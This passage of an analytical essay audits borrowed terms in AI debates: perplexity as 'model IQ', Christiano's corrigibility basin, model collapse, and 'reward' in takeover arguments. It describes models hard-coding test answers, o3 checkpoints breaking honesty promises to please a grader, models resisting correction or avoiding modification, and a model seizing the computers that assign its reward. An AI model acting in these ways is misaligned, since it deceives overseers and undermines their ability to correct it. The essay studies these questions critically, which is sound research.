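5. *Replace the term* with a meaningless symbol, as McDermott did, or with a literal description, and see which inferences survive. This strips out the connotation. It goes wrong if the new description contains a claim of its own, or if the auditor throws out results whose conditions passed step 4.
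6. *Name an observation that would count against the claim*, preferably before looking at the data, as Bi and colleagues did in their finite-size test of grokking. A claim that fits every outcome predicts nothing. The observation also has to be one that would probably turn up if the claim were false.
7. *Restate the claim* at the strength that remains. An auditor who has found a gap is tempted to call the conclusion false, when it may only be unsupported. Authors have the opposite temptation, to add a caveat and keep the old title.

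### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

In November 2026, AI companies were looking for a way to agree on limits to AI development. Researchers were alarmed after METR's report on Anthropic and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). That week, Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards (2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed it in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin, they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

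Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.
2. A model that predicts text better is more intelligent.
3. The more intelligent a model is, the harder it is for people to keep control of it.
4. Therefore, a shared limit on perplexity would help people keep control.

Pachocki and his colleagues propose using more than one measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the proposal as limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. So an audit should examine what perplexity contributes to such a limit, rather than whether it would be enough alone.

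The argument borrows *perplexity* from information theory and *IQ* from psychology. Perplexity has an exact definition: e^L, where L is the average loss per token in nats. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, meaning the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.9 gives 6.7. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for every company's models.

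OpenAI published the loss under the name log-perplexity. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The corresponding perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

### When two perplexities are comparable

Comparing two models by perplexity requires the same units and the same text, which neither model has trained on. The units are easy to overlook. Suppose two models give the same probability to a 1,000-character passage, for a total loss of 500 nats. One splits the passage into 250 tokens, so its loss is 2.0 nats per token and its perplexity is 7.4. The other splits it into 200 tokens, so its loss is 2.5 nats per token and its perplexity is 12.2. Yet they predict the passage equally well, and both have a loss of 0.5 nats per character.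 Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in how text is split into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Comparisons between companies don't currently meet the conditions. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Measuring loss on a shared text would fix this, but the text would have to stay secret, because developers could train on a published one.

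The conditions mostly hold within OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the company scored 13 models on one fixed set of text from its own codebase. *GPT 4.5* quotes a discussion in which OpenAI staff call this code a very good test because they know it is not public. However, the sample is small and contains only code. Smith, Richardson, Dodge and others (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma to measure how well models fit 546 different kinds of text, instead of assuming that a score on one carries over to the rest. A model that predicts a software company's code very well may not predict virology papers well.

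### From prediction to "model IQ"

IQ has formal content too. An IQ score places someone within a population, with the average set at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Psychologists justify the single number by showing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. AI models show a similar pattern, which makes single capability scores possible. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the index uses item response theory to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, based on which models did well on which benchmarks.

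Perplexity can therefore be compared with a broader score. AECI is Anthropic's version of that index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists both numbers for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss after pre-training | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so perplexity puts the two in the wrong order. This result holds even if the points have no fixed size, as Lewis would argue.

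The mismatch comes from reinforcement learning after pre-training, which improves what a model does without changing the base model's published loss. Epoch AI estimates that the training methods behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training computation. Pachocki also notes that writing out a chain of thought helps models solve problems but does not lower their perplexity.

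Premise 2 is reasonable if it is limited to base models from one company. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues against relying on loss as a limit but still uses it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. The premise is false for finished models that had different amounts of reinforcement learning.

The comparison with people does not transfer to perplexity, because no value of perplexity corresponds to "as intelligent as a person" or "twice as intelligent". Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and IQ compares people with one another. But *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. Measured by perplexity, AI overtook people years ago, when it could do very little of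 their work.

Brock (2026) objects more generally, in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. Brock cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who accepted in 1923 that intelligence had to be defined initially as the capacity to do well on intelligence tests. If Brock is right, the question "how much smarter than people?" has no answer. But a limit can work without one. Building codes restrict the height of a house without measuring how imposing it is, and a rule about loss needs only a number that rises or falls with the danger.

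### What survives of the proposal

If we replace "model IQ" with a literal description, the proposal is that no company should train a model whose average loss on a fixed secret text is below some value until the company can show adequate safeguards. This rule is still meaningful, but it no longer sounds like a limit on intelligence, and the case for it has to come from evidence about what models with a given loss can do.

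Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. Starting from 0.76, the loss would reach that range in five or six months at the recent rate, or in roughly three years at the old one. The prediction could therefore soon be proven wrong, if someone wrote down beforehand which capabilities count as transformative. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reaction to the chart, which was that nobody on earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

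Setting a limit on a measure also changes people's incentives. Companies normally want good benchmark scores, but under a floor on perplexity they would want to look worse, which can be easy to arrange. Suppose a model chooses between two options, gives its first choice a probability of 0.9, and is right 90 percent of the time. Its loss is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33. If its developers flatten the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss rises to about 0.44, though all its first choices stay the same. An inspector could undo this by rescaling the probabilities, but there are subtler tricks. Kaplan warns that choices about training and test format can change the measured value. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) uses proofs to reach a related conclusion, that perplexity may be unsuitable for choosing between models.

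Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods (reported in Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Neither possibility makes the measure useless. Most of the mismatched models date from 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI's progress came largely from reinforcement learning. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than before, so it now reflects more of the progress. A METR employee writing as Tenobrus pointed out that a limit on loss also has an advantage over a cap on computing power. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which such a cap would not capture.

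The remaining claim is that loss on a fixed, secret text tracks one important source of AI progress within a single company. A limit on that loss could slow progress from that source, if companies also agreed on measures of what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan proposes several such measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be or who would enforce it, so there is no specific rule to audit yet.

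### The basin of attraction for corrigible AI

An AI system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, for instance by letting people change its goals or switch it off. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in his 2017 essay "Corrigibility" that a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible over time, and that corrigibility marks out a "broad basin of attraction" around acceptable outcomes. Developers would then not have to get an AI system's values exactly right, because they could aim for the basin and let the system correct the remaining errors.

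Christiano supports this with an argument about motives. An agent ordinarily wants its successors to share its own preferences, so any mistake in those preferences persists. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share its overseer's preferences. Even if it understands those preferences only roughly, it knows the overseer would want it to understand them better.

The term comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where it has three parts: a set of possible states, a rule that takes each state to the next, and an attractor, a state (or group of states) that the system approaches. The basin is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up at the attractor. A marble in a bowl is the usual picture, but a rule for a single number x is enough:

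x → x² + c

Let x be an AI system's distance from perfect corrigibility, with 0 as perfect, and let each application of the rule give the distance for its successor. Squaring shrinks distances below 1 and increases those above 1. The constant c is the new error that each handover adds.

- With c = 0, the basin is every starting value from 0 up to 1. A system that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and on towards 0. One that starts at 1.1 goes to 1.21, 1.46 and 2.14 and never returns.
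- With c = 0.09, two values stay where they are, because x² + 0.09 = x when x is 0.1 or 0.9. The basin now ends at 0.9. A system that starts at 0.8 settles at 0.1, so a small fault remains forever.
- With c above 0.25, the equation x² + c = x has no solution and there is no basin at all. At c = 0.3, a system that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.55, 0.60, 0.66, 0.74, 0.85 and 1.02, and after that it moves away faster and faster.

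In the last case the rule applies the same correction, but the new errors outweigh it, and for several generations the system seems to drift only slightly. A basin therefore depends on the size of the errors as well as the direction of the correction, which a picture of a bowl does not show.

### Finding the parts in a real system

To apply the definition to an actual model, one has to say what each of its terms refers to. The "state" could be the model's parameters or its behaviour. If it is the parameters, being "near" a state is a poor guide to behaviour, since a short round of training on insecure code made Betley and colleagues' model misbehave in unrelated conversations. If it is the behaviour, researchers could measure the share of tests in which the model resists correction, but that covers only the situations somebody thought to test.

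The rule of change is even less definite. Developers retrain models, models help to train their successors, and users adapt models for their own purposes. Each of these is a different rule and might have a different basin, or none. A deployed model with fixed parameters has no rule of change, so if it returns to the centre, developers must have moved it. The attractor is also unclear. It could be an agent that accepts every correction or an acceptable outcome, and these differ because a perfectly corrigible agent may help an overseer who asks for something terrible.

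Christiano's essay has no such mapping, and he calls the picture a simplification. He expects that some small changes would push a mind out of the safe region. In his view, the task is to build agents whose likely successors stay in that region.

Stated literally, Christiano claims that an AI system that mostly accepts correction will produce successors that accept it more. The argument about motives still gives a reason to expect some correction, because it never relied on the geometry. But it doesn't justify the word "broad", since nobody has measured the region or even chosen the units. It also doesn't show that the correction would outweigh new errors. A system can want its faults fixed and still fail to find them, and the same difficulty arises when each aligned model is supposed to align the next.

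Yudkowsky holds that the rule of change has the opposite effect. In "AGI Ruin" (2022) he argues that corrigibility is unnatural for a system that plans towards goals, because the system would achieve almost any goal less well if people switched it off. He and Christiano can therefore be read as disagreeing about whether deviations shrink or grow from one version to the next, which neither has measured.

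A developer could test this by training several versions of a model to resist correction in 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent of tests, then having each version prepare the training data for its own successor. If the 10 percent version produces a successor that resists 6 percent of the time, the deviation has shrunk. A successor that resists 13 percent of the time would count against a basin of attraction that extends to 10 percent, because the deviation has grown. Plotting the successors' rates against their parents' would give the missing rule for how resistance changes between generations, at least for this kind of training. Models that recognize the tests could make the result look better than it is.

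The remaining claim is a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism. It justifies this experiment and gives developers a reason to prefer systems that seek correction, but it doesn't justify accepting a larger initial error. The same audit applies to people who call alignment a narrow target or a balance beam, because they too are describing the shape of a space that nobody has defined.

### Terms with many definitions

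In step 2, an auditor sometimes finds that AI researchers use a word in several ways. An extreme case is *model collapse*, the damage that may result from training models on text or images that earlier models produced. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict.

A simple example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a "model" is an estimate of a population's average height, based on 100 people. Individual heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the estimate is typically off by 10/√100 = 1 cm. The model then generates 100 artificial heights around its estimate, with the same standard deviation, and the next model learns from those.

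If each generation *replaces* the old data, every generation adds an independent error of the same size. After k generations the typical error is √k cm, or 10 cm after 100 generations. If each generation *adds* its data to all the earlier data, the new heights are only 1/k of the total in generation k, and their error moves the average by only 1/k as much. The typical error is then

√(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) cm

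which never exceeds √(π²/6), or about 1.28 cm.

Whether the model has collapsed depends on what "collapse" means. If it means any increase in error, the model has collapsed in both cases. If it means that the error grows without limit, the model has collapsed only when new data replace old. If it means that the data lose their variety, the model has collapsed in neither case, because the spread stays at 10 cm by assumption. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), with the same factor of π²/6.

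An audit of a borrowed term writes out its definition next to every use, both in the argument and in the studies it cites, and checks that the definitions match. The argument "Researchers have shown that model collapse occurs, and model collapse would ruin future AI" fails if the research found a small increase in error and the warning is about an unlimited one. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that several of the most alarming scenarios rest on unrealistic conditions and are easy to avoid. That conclusion is not reassuring under every definition, because they also think that some more specific harms are likely and receive too little attention. Someone who answers a worry about losing rare kinds of data by pointing out that the average error stays bounded is also switching definitions, this time to dismiss a concern.

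### Related checklists

Psychologists have long asked whether a test measures what its name refers to, a property Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called *construct validity* in 1955. Andrew Bean and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), for which 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks. Only about 16 percent of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models. The resulting checklist for benchmark designers includes defining the ability to be measured, excluding other abilities from the test, choosing a representative set of tasks, preparing for test questions leaking into training data, and analysing the models' errors.

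Those questions overlap with steps 2 and 3. They would reveal most of the problems with "model IQ" but few of those in the argument about basins, which involves no score. Construct validity concerns whether a number measures what its name implies, while auditing a borrowed term also requires checking whether results from its original field still hold.

REFORMS, a broader list that Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024, has 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning in their research. The questions cover the whole course of a study, from its goal to how far its findings generalize. Scientists who borrow a machine-learning method need this kind of help as much as AI researchers who borrow a law of physics.

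### Whether audits improve judgement

No published experiment seems to have tested whether auditing a borrowed term leads people to better conclusions about AI. Evidence from other fields is moderately encouraging. A 2012 review by Lucy Turner and colleagues found that medical journals that endorsed a reporting checklist published more complete accounts of clinical trials. But complete reporting doesn't make a trial sound, and journals that endorse checklists may differ from the rest in other ways.

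Step 6 has somewhat more direct support. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people studies about the death penalty that supported or contradicted their views. Asking them to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce their bias, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed it.

The closest thing to a test of a whole procedure comes from forecasting tournaments. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that about an hour of training in probability and common biases made volunteers' political forecasts 6 to 11 percent more accurate than those of an untrained group. Unlike forecasters, who find out whether they were right, someone who audits an argument about superintelligence may wait years for any feedback.

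A fair test of the seven steps would give readers a mix of sound borrowings, such as Hopfield's energy function, and unsound ones, such as Fadli's second law, and have half the readers use the steps. The researchers would have to count how many good arguments readers reject as well as how many bad ones, because readers who had merely become suspicious of every technical term would also reject the bad ones.

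## Whether researchers should give up loose terms

The seven steps deal with a term after someone has used it in an argument. Researchers disagree about whether to keep using loose terms. Some would drop suggestive words, and some would redefine them. Others would leave the words alone and criticize bad arguments, and still others would keep loose terms because they lead to discoveries.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, set off a long argument about this in 2024 with a post on the forum LessWrong, *Dreams of AI alignment*. It quotes McDermott on wishful mnemonics and turns his criticism on people who study AI safety. Turner lists about twenty suspect terms, including "reward", "agent", "optimal", "utility" and "power-seeking", and holds that even the useful ones distort people's thinking. He adds that the argument for worrying about AI accidents depends in large part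 on "subtle word games". (In a later version of the post, he left this sentence out and added "hallucination" to the list.)

### The case for dropping suggestive words

Turner's best example came up in the comments, where one reader thought that people would inevitably end up with AI systems that were "goal-directed optimizers". Turner replied that this could mean either that people will have AI systems that act on their own to achieve certain tasks, which he believes, or that those systems will have the particular internal structure that classic alignment theory assumes, which he doesn't. Because one phrase covers both claims, evidence for the first can seem to support the second.

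A similar confusion affected one of Turner's own predictions. He argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning would not, in general, produce models that value reward above everything else. Models later began to cheat on programming tests, for instance by writing the expected answers into the code, and researchers called this "reward hacking". That term covers both finding an unintended way to score well and tampering with the score for its own sake. Turner had predicted only that the second would be rare, but many people took the cheating as a refutation, and he nearly agreed.

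Such confusions may harm newcomers most. Turner estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to word games. *Rigor in AI* (2025) asks researchers to avoid terms whose other meanings could mislead readers about what they refer to. LaCroix and colleagues recommend plain language, while *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes new words for concepts that machines have and people lack. For example, a model's notion of "sentiment" probably differs from a person's more than two people's notions differ from each other.

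### What is left of an argument without "reward"

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Turner that many of the terms are misleading, but said this was hardly evidence that the case for AI risk depends on them. Turner replied that he believed the case does depend on them, but had not meant his post to support that claim. As an example, he said that Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay on how AI training could lead to a takeover relies heavily on the word "reward". Greenblatt disagreed, saying that Cotra's argument would still hold if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" during training.

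The substitution is easiest to follow in a much cruder argument than Cotra's:

1. Developers train a model to maximize reward.
2. A model trained to maximize reward wants reward.
3. A capable model that wants reward could get more of it by seizing the computers that assign it and stopping people from interfering.
4. Therefore, a capable model trained in this way will try to take control.

Line 2 sounds almost too obvious to state, because in everyday English a reward is something the recipient likes. In a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, however, the reward only sets the size of an adjustment. Suppose that a model takes some action with probability p = σ(θ), where σ is an S-shaped curve and θ is an adjustable number. After the model takes the action and receives a reward R, the algorithm changes θ to

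θ + αR(1 − p)

where α is the step size. If θ starts at 0 and α is 0.1, a reward of 1 raises the probability from 50 to 51.2 percent, and a reward of 2 raises it to 52.5 percent. The model need not receive R as an input, and nothing in the calculation makes the model like it.

If we replace "reward" with a literal description, line 1 becomes "training reinforces whatever the model did before it got a high score", and line 2 becomes "a model trained in this way wants high scores". Line 2 now plainly needs evidence, because high scores went together with many other things, such as finished tasks and satisfied users, and the model might have learned to pursue any of these, or nothing consistently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game and learned to run to the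 right instead.

Line 3 survives as a conditional claim. Greenblatt's reply also shows that the argument can work with a weaker line 2. The model only has to pursue *something* that went together with high scores, and for some of those things, such as looking successful to whoever assigns the scores, taking control would help too. The argument then describes a possible route to disaster, whose likelihood depends on what models learn to pursue. Turner's remaining objection is about that likelihood. He thinks that without the word "reward" it is harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals. Greenblatt's own doubts are unrelated to wording. He thinks that very basic precautions, such as training a second copy of the model to recognize bad actions, might defeat this threat.

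The crude argument does depend on a word, but a more careful one need not. Showing that *much* of the case for AI risk consists of word games would require taking the best published arguments, making the substitutions and counting the steps that fail. Turner's evidence is mostly his impression from conversations, in which people who used the words also made the matching mistakes. One commenter objected that a field's success depends on its best work, and that many weak examples can discredit people who avoid the mistakes. This is fair, although the public and legislators often hear only the simplified versions. The count would also have to include reassuring arguments. Another commenter asked whether labeling some graph "awesomeness" and extrapolating it isn't more of a word game.

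### Criticizing the argument instead of the word

Some of Turner's readers would rather people criticized arguments than policed language. One uses "expectation" to mean a probability-weighted average, not an inner consciousness that anticipates things, and would find it tiresome to prove this in every conversation. If a loaded word has produced a bad inference, a critic should be able to translate the argument into neutral terms and point to the faulty step. Turner mostly accepts this. He says he generally objects to a word only when he perceives an actual mistake, and he asks people to replace loaded words at least in their own heads. He disagrees with these readers mainly about how common the mistakes are.

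Translating an argument while someone is still talking is hard, though. One commenter who tries to track both the likely and the literal meaning reports being basically unable to do it when tired. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, suggests asking for a typical example instead. If someone says that "unbounded optimization wants to take over the world", the example might be an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible and so turns every available resource into shoes. A critic can then ask whether anything like current AI would "want" shoes in that way. Wentworth prefers examples to definitions because people often use a word consistently but define it badly, so refuting the definition doesn't refute their actual idea.

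Examples can also mislead. The shoe-making AI shows that *some* goals would give a system a reason to seize resources, but not that training produces such goals. The example is most useful for finding which step in the argument needs evidence.

Literal descriptions can also hide ignorance. Turner suggests replacing "optimal" with a phrase about actions that have maximal expected utility relative to someone's imputed beliefs. But "utility" is on his own list of suspect terms, and a commenter asked what a belief is and how anyone would know they had imputed one correctly. The same commenter thought "trained by reinforcement learning" was a poor substitute for "agency", because nobody yet knows what agency is and a precise phrase makes that easy to forget. Another commenter, whose username is the alignment theory term "mesaoptimizer", no longer endorses that term and admits to having confused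 such words with real training processes dozens of times. But he has also come to think that vague terms contain valuable information, provided nobody equivocates with them.

### Redefining a word

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described *explication*, a method for replacing a vague concept with an exact one for some purpose. An explication can be more or less useful, but not true or false. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) applies his four criteria to definitions of intelligence. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful for research and simple. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would fail on similarity, however well it met the other three. Carnap's own example was "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which he called *piscis*, because they could make more general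 statements about the animals it covers.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the preparation this takes, including collecting examples and counterexamples, comparing related concepts and asking what people use the old word for.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, in effect explicate the idea that a model wants reward. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. To measure it, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a task in which they could keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish.

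The models came from the reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 and had no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version's figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training. The researchers also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of the three the model was trained to please each time.

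This definition does well on exactness, and it is fruitful because it can distinguish two models that behave identically in ordinary tests. It is less simple to apply, since every comparison requires training two copies. A simpler version that described only one party's preference failed because models inferred that the other parties would want the same thing.

In 1963, P. F. Strawson objected to explication, Carnap's method of replacing everyday concepts with exact scientific ones. He argued that the replacement does not help someone who is puzzled by the everyday concept, just as a man who wishes he understood the human heart does not want a physiology textbook. Philosophers usually summarize this as the complaint that explication changes the subject. Pinder, in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, considers that summary unfair and argues that existing replies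 do not answer the full critique. According to *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, the method is nevertheless enjoying a revival, and Patrick Maher has defended it against Strawson.

Whether Højmark and colleagues changed the subject depends on the question being asked. Their measurement directly answers a developer who wants to know whether a model will break promises to please its grader, at least for tasks like these. It can't settle Turner's question, which was whether models come to value reward for its own sake, because the definition also covers models that please the grader for some other reason, such as to avoid being modified. This matters for safety because a model trying to avoid modification has no reason to behave well once its graders lose their power over it. A researcher who redefines a word should therefore state which part of the old meaning the new definition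 leaves out.

### How "reward" explained dopamine

Exact definitions can open up new questions. *Explicational statistics* (2026) cites the mathematician Timothy Gowers's example of the derivative, without which people could not conceive of certain problems. But researchers at the start of an investigation often don't know enough to write an exact definition. In his 1979 essay "Metaphor and Theory Change", the philosopher Richard Boyd argued that this is why some metaphors are part of a theory. A teacher who compares an atom to the solar system can also describe the atom literally, but when psychologists began to describe thinking as information processing, they had no literal account to give instead. The loose term let them refer to something whose nature they had yet to discover, and gave them a reason to find out where the comparison held.

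"Reward" developed this way. Psychologists used the term in research on conditioning, and in 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn in proportion to surprise, the difference between the reward they receive and the reward they predicted. This explained why a rat that already knows a light means food learns little about a tone later played with the light. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought the idea into computing, where it led to Sutton's temporal-difference rule.

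The rule then returned to biology. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice, sometimes after a signal such as a light. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the neurons' activity matched the rule's prediction error. If a drop of juice counts as 1, the simplest version looks like this:

| Event | Prediction error | Activity of dopamine neurons |
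|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 − 0 = +1 | Burst |
| A trained monkey sees the light | 1 − 0 = +1 | Burst |
| Juice arrives after the light, as expected | 1 − 1 = 0 | Little change |
| No juice arrives after the light | 0 − 1 = −1 | Drop, at the time the juice was due |

The metaphor became testable once it had an equation whose terms matched things researchers could measure. The equation predicted the direction and timing of the signal, so the recordings could have contradicted it. It also competed with the explanation that dopamine simply signals pleasure, which predicted that the neurons would respond to the juice every time. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested cause and effect by activating rats' dopamine neurons just as an expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about an added signal that they would otherwise have mostly ignored.

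The word lost part of its everyday meaning. Kent Berridge and colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine still make the facial expressions that go with enjoying sugar, so the dopamine signal is not the same as pleasure. Neuroscientists still argue about the equation, and some now favour a rule in which animals look back from a reward to what caused it.

This success is awkward for McDermott, who complained in 1976 that behaviourists had ruined the word "learning", a remark Turner quotes with approval. Research on conditioning, the behaviourists' own subject, gave computer scientists one of their most useful ideas. But one success doesn't show that loose borrowing usually works, and people tend to forget the failures, such as physicists' expectation that atoms would vibrate like tuning forks. Researchers who find "goal-directed optimizer" a promising idea could take the same route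 as those who studied dopamine, which would require naming something that a model with one overall goal would do and a model with many separate habits would not.
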